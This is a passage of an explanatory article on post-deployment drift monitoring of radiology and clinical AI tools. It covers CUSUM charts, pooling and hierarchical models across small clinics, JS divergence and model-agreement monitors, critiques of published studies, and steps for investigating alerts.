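Four charts signalled drift. The first product over-reported diffuse upper airspace opacity and under-reported both aortic arch calcification and unfolded aorta (a widened curve in the main artery, common in old age). The second over-reported mediastinal mass, a growth in the middle of the chest. Neither vendor updated its model during the study, so a new version can't have caused the signals.

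Chance might explain the four signals. Luis and colleagues didn't correct for multiple charts or state how many findings they charted. If they charted 40 findings for each of the two products, the 80 charts would produce four false alarms on average at a 5% false alarm rate per chart. With 20 findings, chance would produce four or more signals about 14% of the time if the charts were independent. The two aortic signals may also reflect one change, since both conditions are common in the same older patients. The researchers acknowledge that some signals may be due to chance, but they also cite the small number of signals as evidence that this kind of monitoring can avoid alert fatigue, a claim that can't be assessed without knowing the number of charts.

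The study's input monitor has a similar problem. Its threshold for outliers came from the 90th percentile of the scores of the same images it was checking, so it was bound to flag nearly a tenth of them, however good they were. It flagged 78 of 898 images, and most of those that staff reviewed did have faults such as poor positioning.

All these results come from one trust. The platform kept raw monitoring data for only 30 days, and the researchers extracted the second trust's data after that, so they lost its input and output results. They recommend longer retention or automatic archiving. This is essential for a clinic with 30 scans a month, because a 30-day limit would leave it with about 30 scans at any time. Every remedy that accumulates evidence needs years of records. The clinic's log should also include the patient characteristics used in risk adjustment.

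### Pooling cases across sites

Ten clinics with 30 scans each can pool their results, giving 300 scans a month with 15 expected positives. If they alert at 24 or more positives, the false-alarm rate is 1.7%, about the same as for one clinic that alerts at five or more. If the share of positive scans rises from 5% to 8% at every clinic, the pooled clinics detect it in 53% of months, compared with 9% for a single clinic. Pooling works well for changes that reach all sites together, such as a new version of the tool.

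Pooling works badly for local changes. If only one of the ten clinics rises to 8%, the pooled chart raises an alert in about 3% of months, while that clinic's own chart does so in 9%. A network therefore needs both kinds of chart, with stricter limits to allow for the extra tests. Clinics also differ in their normal rates, so the pooled chart should add up the differences between each clinic's count and its own expected count. Otherwise a busy month at the clinic with the sickest patients will look like drift.

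Clinics can share counts without sharing images. In FAMOS, each trust processed its own data and sent out only aggregated results. A clinic also has to find partners that use the same tool. For the NHS, the Royal College of Radiologists suggests using its registry of deployed AI.

American clinics can join a national registry that, according to the American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI FAQs*, compares a site's results with national benchmarks and with facilities of a similar type and region. Sites submit image metadata, AI results, patient demographics and the text of radiology reports, from which a language model extracts findings to compare with the AI's. Registration costs $500 once, and participation fees run from $1,500 for the smallest practices to $12,500. A benchmark gives a small clinic a better idea of what rate to expect, but it doesn't reduce the noise in the clinic's own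 30 scans.

Hierarchical models are a compromise between separate and pooled monitoring. They treat each clinic's rate as one draw from a spread of rates across the network, and estimate it by combining the clinic's data with the network's. Suppose clinics average 5% and most have normal rates between 2% and 8%. That is roughly equivalent to giving each clinic 200 imaginary scans with 10 positives, so

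estimated rate = (10 + positives) / (200 + scans).

A new clinic with 6 positives in its first 60 scans would estimate a positive rate of 10% from its own data. The model gives 16/260, or 6.2%. This approach, which statisticians call borrowing strength, usually gets closer to the truth because small samples often overshoot.

Pulling a clinic's estimate towards the average can cause false alerts if the clinic really is different. If it treats sicker patients and its normal rate is 10%, the model's baseline of 6.2% is too low. Five or more positives would occur by chance in about 3.5% of months at the baseline rate, but in 18% at the clinic's true rate. The pull also delays real alerts. After a jump from 5% to 15%, three months of data would typically raise the estimate only to 8.1%.

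This trade-off also arises in clinical trials that borrow control patients from earlier studies. *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) notes that pooling reduces variance when the groups are exchangeable, but causes bias and can inflate false positives when diagnostic criteria or patients differ. One response is to borrow only if a test finds the groups similar. *Sample size reassessment in Bayesian hybrid clinical trials* (2025) develops such a "test and pool" design using a measure based on the Hellinger distance. In one scenario, the design allows a 15% chance of borrowing even when the control patients have drifted by a clinically important amount. It can reduce the number of patients a trial needs, but its false-positive rate still rises in some settings.

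A similarity test is even less useful for drift monitoring at a small clinic. If 30 scans are too few to show that the clinic has changed, they are also too few to show that it differs from the rest of the network, so the clinic will nearly always pass the test and borrow the network's data. It is safer to use the network's data to set the clinic's baseline, then use the clinic's own cases to monitor changes from that baseline.

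A hierarchical model can detect a change that separate charts miss, as it did in the FAMOS study. Four readers at the second trust each accepted or rejected 180 AI results over ten sessions. None of their individual CUSUM charts crossed its limit. A model that combined the readers' data, while allowing each reader a different starting level, detected a rise in acceptance (p = 0.020), from about 70% at the start to a fitted 83% at the tenth session. Without correct answers to check against, the researchers couldn't tell whether the readers had learned when to trust the AI or had stopped questioning it.

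### Checks that need only a few cases

Running stored test cases through the tool avoids sampling noise because the patients never change. If a fixed model gives a different output for the same image, something in the software has changed, and a single case can show this. In the leukaemia laboratory, a prepared file goes through the whole analysis at the start of each user's shift. The system computes a hash, a short code that depends on the file's exact contents, and compares it with the code recorded during validation.

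With test cases, the clinic would immediately detect that a tool had stopped flagging anything, which takes three months using its patients' results. The clinic can also use test cases to compare software versions after an update. Some imaging tools' scores may vary slightly between computers, so a clinic may prefer to allow a small tolerance instead of requiring an exact match.

However, stored cases can't reveal changes that happen before an image reaches the tool. In the Scottish mammography data, stored images would have received the same scores before and after the upgrade, while the recall rate for new patients tripled. To detect that kind of change early, a clinic has to watch for its cause. The Mayo Clinic's monitor alerts staff when an image's stored information contains a value that hasn't appeared before, such as a new scanner model. One scan is enough to trigger the alert, and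 the clinic can then review the next 20 or 30 outputs closely.

Counting how often the tool runs is also useful. Two of the Mayo Clinic's algorithms stopped receiving images, one because someone had renamed a scan series and the other after a change in the computer systems. Staff noticed because the weekly counts fell to zero. For a tool that averages seven runs a week, an empty week happens by chance about once in 1,000 weeks if patients arrive independently. For one that averages three, it happens about once in 20 weeks, so the team would have to wait for a second or third empty week.

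Even when an algorithm runs often, some patterns in its failures take a long time to notice. One Mayo Clinic algorithm, which outlines arteries in the head and neck and runs about 160 times a week, often failed to produce a result. Cook and colleagues report that each failure looked unique when staff examined it alone. When staff reviewed the failures together in the yearly review, they found that most came from new photon-counting CT scanners, whose images were often too large or had slices that were too thin. A small clinic may see only a few failures a year, so it has even more reason to schedule such a review.

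The leukaemia laboratory also rechecks a sample of negative results, which gives direct evidence of missed disease. Every six months, experts review 84 of about 444 negative cases. If they find at most one error, the laboratory can be 95% confident that at least 95% of its negatives are correct. They found one in the first cycle. A clinic with fewer cases would have to review almost as many. With 30 scans a month, it would have about 171 negatives in six months and would have to review 73 of them for the same assurance, or 12 a month compared with the laboratory's 14.

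### Who sets the thresholds, and what follows an alert

Small clinics can also reduce the burden of each false alarm, which lets them use more sensitive limits. In *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology*, Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues (2026) propose a system in which alerts lead to tiered escalation and a search for the root cause. The system tracks how stable the tool's inputs and outputs are over time, and how far its predictions diverge from a baseline taken when the tool goes live. People choose which cases to review first based partly on how uncertain the tool is about each one.

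In one example, a team tracks weekly rolling JS divergence for studies from one scanner. A software update comes in week 6, and the divergence crosses the threshold in week 7. In week 8 the team investigates and makes a limited rollback, pausing the AI that sorts scans by urgency while they correct errors in how the system prepares images. They retest the AI before returning it to use, and the divergence is back to normal by week 10. Pausing one tool on one scanner is a proportionate response, and checking scanners separately helps locate the fault.

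That approach needs a busy scanner. Suppose a scanner produces seven scans a week, the tool flags 5% of them on average, and each divergence covers a single week. A week with one flagged scan is the closest possible match to the baseline, yet its JS divergence is 0.0128. That is almost seven times the divergence of 0.0019 for a true rise from 5% to 8%, the change the clinic wants to find. A clinic this small could still compute the divergence every week but include several months of cases each time, or it could use CUSUM.

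Tiered escalation is more useful to a clinic with few cases. At 30 scans a month, the clinic could respond to three positives by having a radiologist look at those three images again. Three positives would occur by chance about twice a year, and the review would take a few minutes. After five positives, the clinic could check the software versions and run the stored test cases. It could pause the tool only after a failed test case or a confirmed run of wrong outputs. A hospital with 200 cases a day can't treat alerts so lightly, because each one may involve hundreds of scans.

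Professional guidance recommends such plans but lets each department set the numbers. The Royal College of Radiologists states that local governance meetings should define how often to audit, how many cases to include and when to escalate, in proportion to clinical risk and workload. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends that pathology departments define warning and stop thresholds that lead to investigation, escalation or, if safety is at risk, temporary suspension. It describes retraining as an option once the cause is known, not as an automatic response.

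Letting departments set the numbers is reasonable, because a limit that suits a large hospital would fail at a small clinic, but a department may have no statistician to work them out. In the College's one illustration, disagreement between the AI and radiologists about collapsed lungs rises from 3% to 8% over two consecutive audits, prompting a review of the affected cases and closer monitoring. Detecting that increase with 80% power, using a one-sided 5% test, would require about 260 cases per audit. With 30 cases per audit, one disagreement is 3% and three are 10%. A tool whose true disagreement rate is still 3% would produce three or more disagreements in 6% of audits that size.

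## Whether changed outputs mean a worse model

A divergence too large to be chance shows that a model's outputs have changed, but not whether the model is now wrong more often. As the earlier flu and diabetes models show, either outputs or accuracy can change without the other.

Suppose a tool reads 1,000 chest X-rays a month for pneumonia, with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. In an ordinary month, 100 of the patients have pneumonia, and during an outbreak, 300 do.

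| | Ordinary month, pneumonia | Ordinary month, no pneumonia | Outbreak, pneumonia | Outbreak, no pneumonia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 90 | 90 | 270 | 70 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 810 | 30 | 630 |

The tool flags 340 patients in the second month, up from 180 in the first. The JS divergence between the two months is 0.017, about 17 times the level that chance alone exceeds in 5% of comparisons. Yet sensitivity and specificity are still 90%, and flagged patients are now more likely to have pneumonia (79%, up from 50%). The department may still need to act, because the tool now misses 30 cases a month instead of 10.

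In the second example, the patients stay the same, but a fault in the hospital's software attaches each result to the next patient in the queue.

| | Before the fault, pneumonia | Before the fault, no pneumonia | After the fault, pneumonia | After the fault, no pneumonia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 90 | 90 | 18 | 162 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 810 | 82 | 738 |

Sensitivity falls from 90% to 18% because the tool now flags the wrong patients. It flags 180 patients in both months, so the distribution of its outputs is unchanged and every divergence measure is zero. A longer window or finer bins would make no difference.

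### Three chest X-ray models in 2020

Venugopal and colleagues tested temporal stability in 2023 along with a second measure, predictive divergence, which compares a main model's outputs with those of "support models" that do the same task on the same patients. They take low divergence as a sign that the main model is accurate, which would let the measure substitute for labels.

The researchers used 3,993 frontal chest X-rays from one imaging clinic. They ran three commercial models, AI1, AI2 and AI3, to detect consolidation, an area of lung filled with fluid or other material, as in pneumonia. The reference X-rays came from August to October 2019 and the rest from February to June 2020. The researchers treat June as the start of the first COVID-19 wave.

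The table gives the study's JS figures for temporal stability. The last two columns show what sampling noise would produce if those figures are JS distances computed with natural logarithms over ten well-filled bins. These two columns are calculations, not results from the study.

| Comparison | X-rays | AI1 | AI2 | AI3 | Typical noise | Noise exceeds this in 5% of comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
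| February with 2019 | 489 and 969 | 0.056 | 0.048 | 0.078 | 0.057 | 0.081 |
| March with February | 646 and 489 | 0.051 | 0.031 | 0.080 | 0.062 | 0.087 |
| April with March | 543 and 646 | 0.051 | 0.020 | 0.110 | 0.060 | 0.085 |
| May with April | 352 and 543 | 0.105 | 0.070 | 0.183 | 0.071 | 0.100 |
| June with May | 994 and 352 | 0.435 | 0.505 | 0.465 | 0.064 | 0.090 |

The June figures are far too large to be noise. They jumped for all three models in the same month, and a shared cause in the patients or the images is much more likely than three separate software faults. The number of X-rays also nearly tripled from May to June, which suggests that different people were coming to the clinic. More patients with pneumonia would produce more positive outputs even if each model read X-rays as well as before. But the figures would also jump if the models misread the new disease, and nobody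 labelled the June X-rays, so we can't tell which happened. Venugopal and colleagues suggest that the models may need recalibration, but that doesn't follow from these numbers. Kore and colleagues, who had labels for their Canadian X-rays, found that average AUROC hardly changed during the first wave.

Many of the earlier figures may be noise. Under the assumptions in the table, AI1's first three values are no higher than an unchanged model would typically give. Its May value of 0.105, which the researchers describe as a significant shift that may need review, is just above the 5% limit. An unchanged model would give a value that high by chance about once in 38 comparisons, and the table has 12 comparisons before June. May also had the fewest X-rays. AI3's April and May values are clearly above the limit, so AI3 probably did change before the pandemic reached the data. The assumptions fit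 AI2 less well. Ten well-filled bins would almost never give a value as low as its 0.020, so most of its scores probably fell into fewer bins.

If the figures are instead JS divergences over ten bins, typical noise is only 0.003 to 0.005, so all three models were changing every month. Using a hundred bins would bring the noise back up to roughly 0.04 to 0.06. Venugopal and colleagues give the formula for JS divergence, but not the number of bins, the base of the logarithm, a false-alarm rate, or whether their software took the square root. The published figures are therefore not enough to tell whether AI1 and AI2 were steady in the spring of 2020.

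The alert threshold is just as unclear, because no single rule fits all of the researchers' judgments. They use a "tolerance range of 20 percent", and they judge a divergence of 0.116 between AI1 and AI2 to be within it and one of 0.272 to be outside it, which suggests a limit of 0.2. But they also describe AI1's 0.105 as crossing the tolerance range. If the 20% refers to a relative increase, AI1's rise from 0.051 to 0.105 exceeds it, but so does AI2's rise from 0.020 to 0.070, which they place within tolerance.

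The researchers compared consecutive months instead of using the moving average they had proposed, so their figures don't show how far the June outputs were from those of 2019. If the figures are JS distances, the triangle inequality limits what that distance could be. AI3's four steps before June add up to 0.451, so a June step of 0.465 could have taken it to within 0.014 of its 2019 outputs. Its June jump may in principle have been largely a return to its old behaviour. For AI1, the smallest possible distance is 0.17. Comparing June directly with the 2019 reference would have measured the distance without extra data.

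### When agreement between models rises

The figures for predictive divergence are harder still to interpret as accuracy.

| Period | AI1 and AI2 | AI1 and AI3 | AI2 and AI3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August–October 2019 | 0.116 | 0.547 | 0.590 |
| February 2020 | 0.094 | 0.533 | 0.571 |
| March | 0.124 | 0.514 | 0.584 |
| April | 0.143 | 0.538 | 0.609 |
| May | 0.112 | 0.515 | 0.568 |
| June | 0.272 | 0.173 | 0.228 |

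AI1 was the main model, and AI2 and AI3 were support models. In June, AI1's divergence from AI2 more than doubled, which by the researchers' rule means AI1 had become less accurate. But its divergence from AI3 fell by two-thirds, which by the same rule means it had become more accurate. The average of the two divergences fell from 0.31 to 0.22, so a team that averaged them would have concluded that AI1 improved as the pandemic arrived.

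Venugopal and colleagues doubt the improved agreement. They suggest that AI3 had always reported too much consolidation, and that its outputs looked right during the pandemic because more patients really had it. A simple calculation supports this explanation. Suppose one model has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%, and another flags too many patients, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 40%. When 5% of patients have the disease, the first model flags 9% of patients and the second flags 62%. When half of them have it, the models flag 45% and 78%. The JS distance between their outputs falls from 0.41 to 0.24, although neither model's sensitivity or specificity has changed.

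The same doubt applies to the low divergence between AI1 and AI2 before June, because two models can agree while both are wrong. *Ensuring Real-Time Reliability* (Khubchandani, Venugopal and colleagues), a conference abstract on the same study, still repeats the claim that lower divergence indicates higher accuracy.

Another weakness of predictive divergence is that it compares only monthly totals. Two models could each flag 200 of 1,000 patients, with no patient flagged by both, and the divergence between them would be zero.

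### Comparing models one scan at a time

*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) avoids this weakness by comparing models on each scan. Its ensembled monitoring model, developed at Stanford, consists of five neural networks trained on 18,370 labelled studies from a public dataset to detect bleeding inside the skull on head CT scans. For each new scan, the monitor counts how many of the five agree with the hospital's commercial product. It needs no access to the product's internal workings and, once trained, no labels.

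The researchers used 2,919 CT studies, 45% of which showed a bleed, to test a product cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration.

| | Product right | Product wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All five networks agree with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagrees | 848 | 454 |

The product was wrong on 9% of the scans where all five networks agreed with it and 35% of the others, so agreement does help predict accuracy. But all five networks shared nearly a quarter of the product's errors. Most of these shared errors were missed bleeds. The product missed 532 of the 1,315 bleeds, and all five networks also missed 117 of those. Of the scans that all six models called clear, 12% contained a bleed. If only 5% of scans showed a bleed and the error rates stayed the same, this would drop to just under 1%. The shared errors mostly involved very small bleeds or features that look like blood, and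 Fang and colleagues warn that full agreement could give clinicians false confidence in such cases.

Disagreement also means that a radiologist has to look again. The researchers asked for a second look at a negative result only when all five networks contradicted it. Where 30% of scans showed a bleed, this raised the accuracy of negative results by 3.4%, with unnecessary reviews in 1.1% of cases. Where 5% did, the gain was 0.41%, with unnecessary reviews in 1.4% of cases. These gains assume that the radiologist is always right the second time.

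Fang and colleagues suggest tracking agreement between models by day, week or month as a sign of drift, though they haven't tested this. It would help in the example where results are attached to the wrong patients. If a second model is as accurate as the tool, makes independent mistakes and receives the right images, the two agree on 82% of patients before the fault and 70% after it, while the divergence between their output distributions stays at zero.

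But agreement also depends on the patients. In the Stanford data, bleed size most strongly influenced whether the models agreed about a positive case, so a month with many small bleeds would lower agreement even if the product were unchanged. A new scanner might also mislead all six models in the same way, leaving agreement high. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), a Stanford HAI policy brief by members of the team, acknowledges that measuring uncertainty is only one part of oversight, since flawed input data and poor image quality can also undermine a model.

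### Which shifts did harm in seven Toronto hospitals

Checking whether a detected shift is harmful requires labels. Subasri and colleagues had labels for 143,049 patients on the general medical wards of seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. Their model predicted each day whether a patient would die in hospital within the next two weeks, an outcome hospitals learn quickly.

The detector used only the model's outputs, and compared an earlier set with a recent one using the maximum mean discrepancy, a kernel two-sample test. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two items are. The test adds the average similarity between pairs within one set to the average within the other, then subtracts twice the average similarity between pairs drawn from different sets. The result is close to zero if both sets come from the same distribution. This combination worked best of those the researchers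 tried on artificial shifts. To find when changes occurred, they ran it over 14-day rolling windows, partly because the average hospital stay was just under two weeks.

The detector found shifts between age groups, between types of hospital, and among patients who came from nursing homes or other acute hospitals. It found none between men and women. It also found shifts when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, BNP and D-dimer, but not when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a marker of heart damage.

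Accuracy fell after many of these shifts, but unevenly. After the changes in blood tests, AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. It also fell by 0.26 for diseases of the nervous system after the BNP change, and by 0.16 for digestive diseases after the D-dimer change. The error estimates come from training the model five times from different starting points, so they may understate the uncertainty in diagnosis groups with few patients.

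Moving a model from community hospitals to academic ones gave mixed results. For patients aged 65 or over, AUROC fell by 0.05. For younger patients, AUROC rose by 0.07, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how many of the flagged patients die, fell by 0.26. This area shrinks when deaths become rarer, even if the model ranks patients as well as before. Part of the apparent harm may therefore be the reverse of the effect shown in the first table of this section.

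These results show that shifts in outputs can accompany serious losses of accuracy, especially in subgroups. The researchers chose most of the comparisons for their potential to cause harm, so the results don't establish how often an alert in routine use would accompany such a loss.

Subasri and colleagues also tested whether updating the model after alerts helped. They replayed the period from March 2019 to August 2020 day by day and retrained the model on recent patients when the detector found a shift. The best settings used the previous 60 days of data, 1,000 hospital stays for each test and a p-value threshold of 0.01. Updating after alerts worked better than updating at fixed intervals, and during the pandemic it also worked better than not updating. Training for longer made the model overfit and lose what it had learned earlier.

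The researchers report that updating the model raised its AUROC by 0.44 over the unchanged model, which is hard to believe. AUROC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than guessing, yet they report AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.87 for the model in different diagnosis groups. A smaller improvement is more credible. Updating of this kind also needs recent labels, which a cancer-screening service wouldn't have.

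### Investigating an alert

After an alert, a team can start with the easiest checks, the first of which is looking up software versions. According to the Royal College of Radiologists, UK regulations have required providers since October 2024 to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation. The inventory must include the current version and the year of its installation. A year is too vague to explain an alert in a particular week, so the team should record the exact date, and do the same for scanner software.

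If a new version went live shortly before the alert, the team can run the same scans through the old and new versions. The College describes a department that did this after an update to a tool for measuring lung nodules. The versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients the size measurements differed enough to change the follow-up. This comparison rules out a change in patients as the cause of the differences, but it doesn't show which version was right.

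The next check is to split the outputs by scanner, site and care setting. A jump on one scanner suggests a technical fault, as in the Scottish mammography upgrade, while a similar rise everywhere suggests a new version of the tool or a change in disease. This works best if the team already knows what is normal for each group. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* (2026) recommends keeping a local profile of each model's sensitivity, specificity and alert volume, broken down by scanner, imaging protocol, care setting and patient type.

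Splitting can also show that only the mix of patients has changed. Suppose a tool flags 30% of inpatients and 10% of outpatients. If inpatients go from a quarter of all X-rays to half, the overall rate rises from 15% to 20%, although the rate within each group is the same. To adjust for this, the team applies the old mix to the new rates: 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 10% = 15%. If the adjusted figure were still 20%, the change in mix would not explain the rise.

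With many patient characteristics, a regression model can make the same adjustment, as in the FAMOS study. Luis and colleagues adjusted only for age and sex, although they also recorded whether each patient was an inpatient, the direction of the X-ray and the season. They acknowledge that their adjustment may not cover all differences between patients, so a change in any factor they did not adjust for could have contributed to their four drift signals.

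Adjusting for too much is also a mistake. If the regression includes the scanner's software version, the extra flags after an upgrade will count as expected, and the monitor will no longer raise an alert about them. It is safer to adjust for patient characteristics and split the data by equipment.

Sometimes these checks leave two explanations, a real rise in disease or a change in the images. In the first example, if the tool is as accurate as before, the team could estimate the new prevalence by rearranging the formula for the share flagged. With 34% flagged and a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, the estimate is (0.34 − 0.10)/0.80, or 30%. But a scanner fault that raised the flagged share to 34% would give the same estimate, so the calculation can't show whether the tool is still as accurate.

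Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, get round this by looking at the images as well. They summarise each image with a network trained without disease labels, then proceed as follows:

1. Estimate the new prevalence from the model's outputs.
2. Resample the labelled reference set so that it has this prevalence.
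3. Compare the recent images with the resampled reference. If they no longer differ, attribute the shift to prevalence.
4. If they still differ, conclude that the images have changed. If the outputs differed before the resampling but not after it, conclude that prevalence has changed too.

On chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, the method correctly identified 85% of prevalence shifts with 500 recent images. It correctly identified 89% of shifts between scanners or image sources with 500 images, or 250 examinations in the mammography data. When both types of shift occurred together, it needed 1,000 images to reach 85%. With 250 mammography examinations, a test on the outputs alone detected only 25% of scanner shifts, while nearly all the tests on image features detected at least 80%.

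Recalibrating the outputs can correct for a change in prevalence, but Roschewitz and colleagues warn that it may make the model considerably worse if the images changed instead. They created their shifts by resampling existing datasets, so a diseased lung looked the same before and after. COVID-19 brought both more pneumonia and a new kind of it, so their method for identifying the type of shift would probably have reported a mixed shift. It also can't distinguish new equipment from new kinds of patients, since both change the images.

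Labelling a sample is the most direct check, and the sample can be small because the alert has narrowed the question. In the outbreak example, 79% of the flagged patients have pneumonia. If prevalence had stayed at 10% and all the extra flags were false, only 90 of the 340 flagged patients would have it, or 26%. A radiologist reviewing 20 flagged X-rays chosen at random should therefore confirm about 16 if disease has risen and about five if the extra flags are false. If the team concludes that disease has risen when the radiologist confirms at least 11, it will be wrong less than 1% of the time under either explanation. The sample should come from the scanner or patient group where the change occurred, because good results from elsewhere would make a problem there harder to detect.

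The radiologist should read these images without seeing the tool's result. Venugopal and colleagues point out that clinicians may adjust their reports to match the AI, which would make the tool look more accurate than it is. The Royal College of Radiologists accepts comparisons with routine reports for tracking change over time, as long as the method stays the same. It recommends manual review to establish the truth when a department calculates sensitivity or specificity.

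The team can't learn what the tool has missed from flagged cases alone, so it also needs to label some unflagged ones. When results go to the wrong patients, as in the second example, about ten of every 100 unflagged patients have pneumonia, compared with about one when the tool is working. A review of 100 unflagged X-rays would probably reveal the fault. But the output distribution hasn't changed, so no alert would prompt the review. A department will find such a fault this way only if it checks unflagged cases on a regular schedule.
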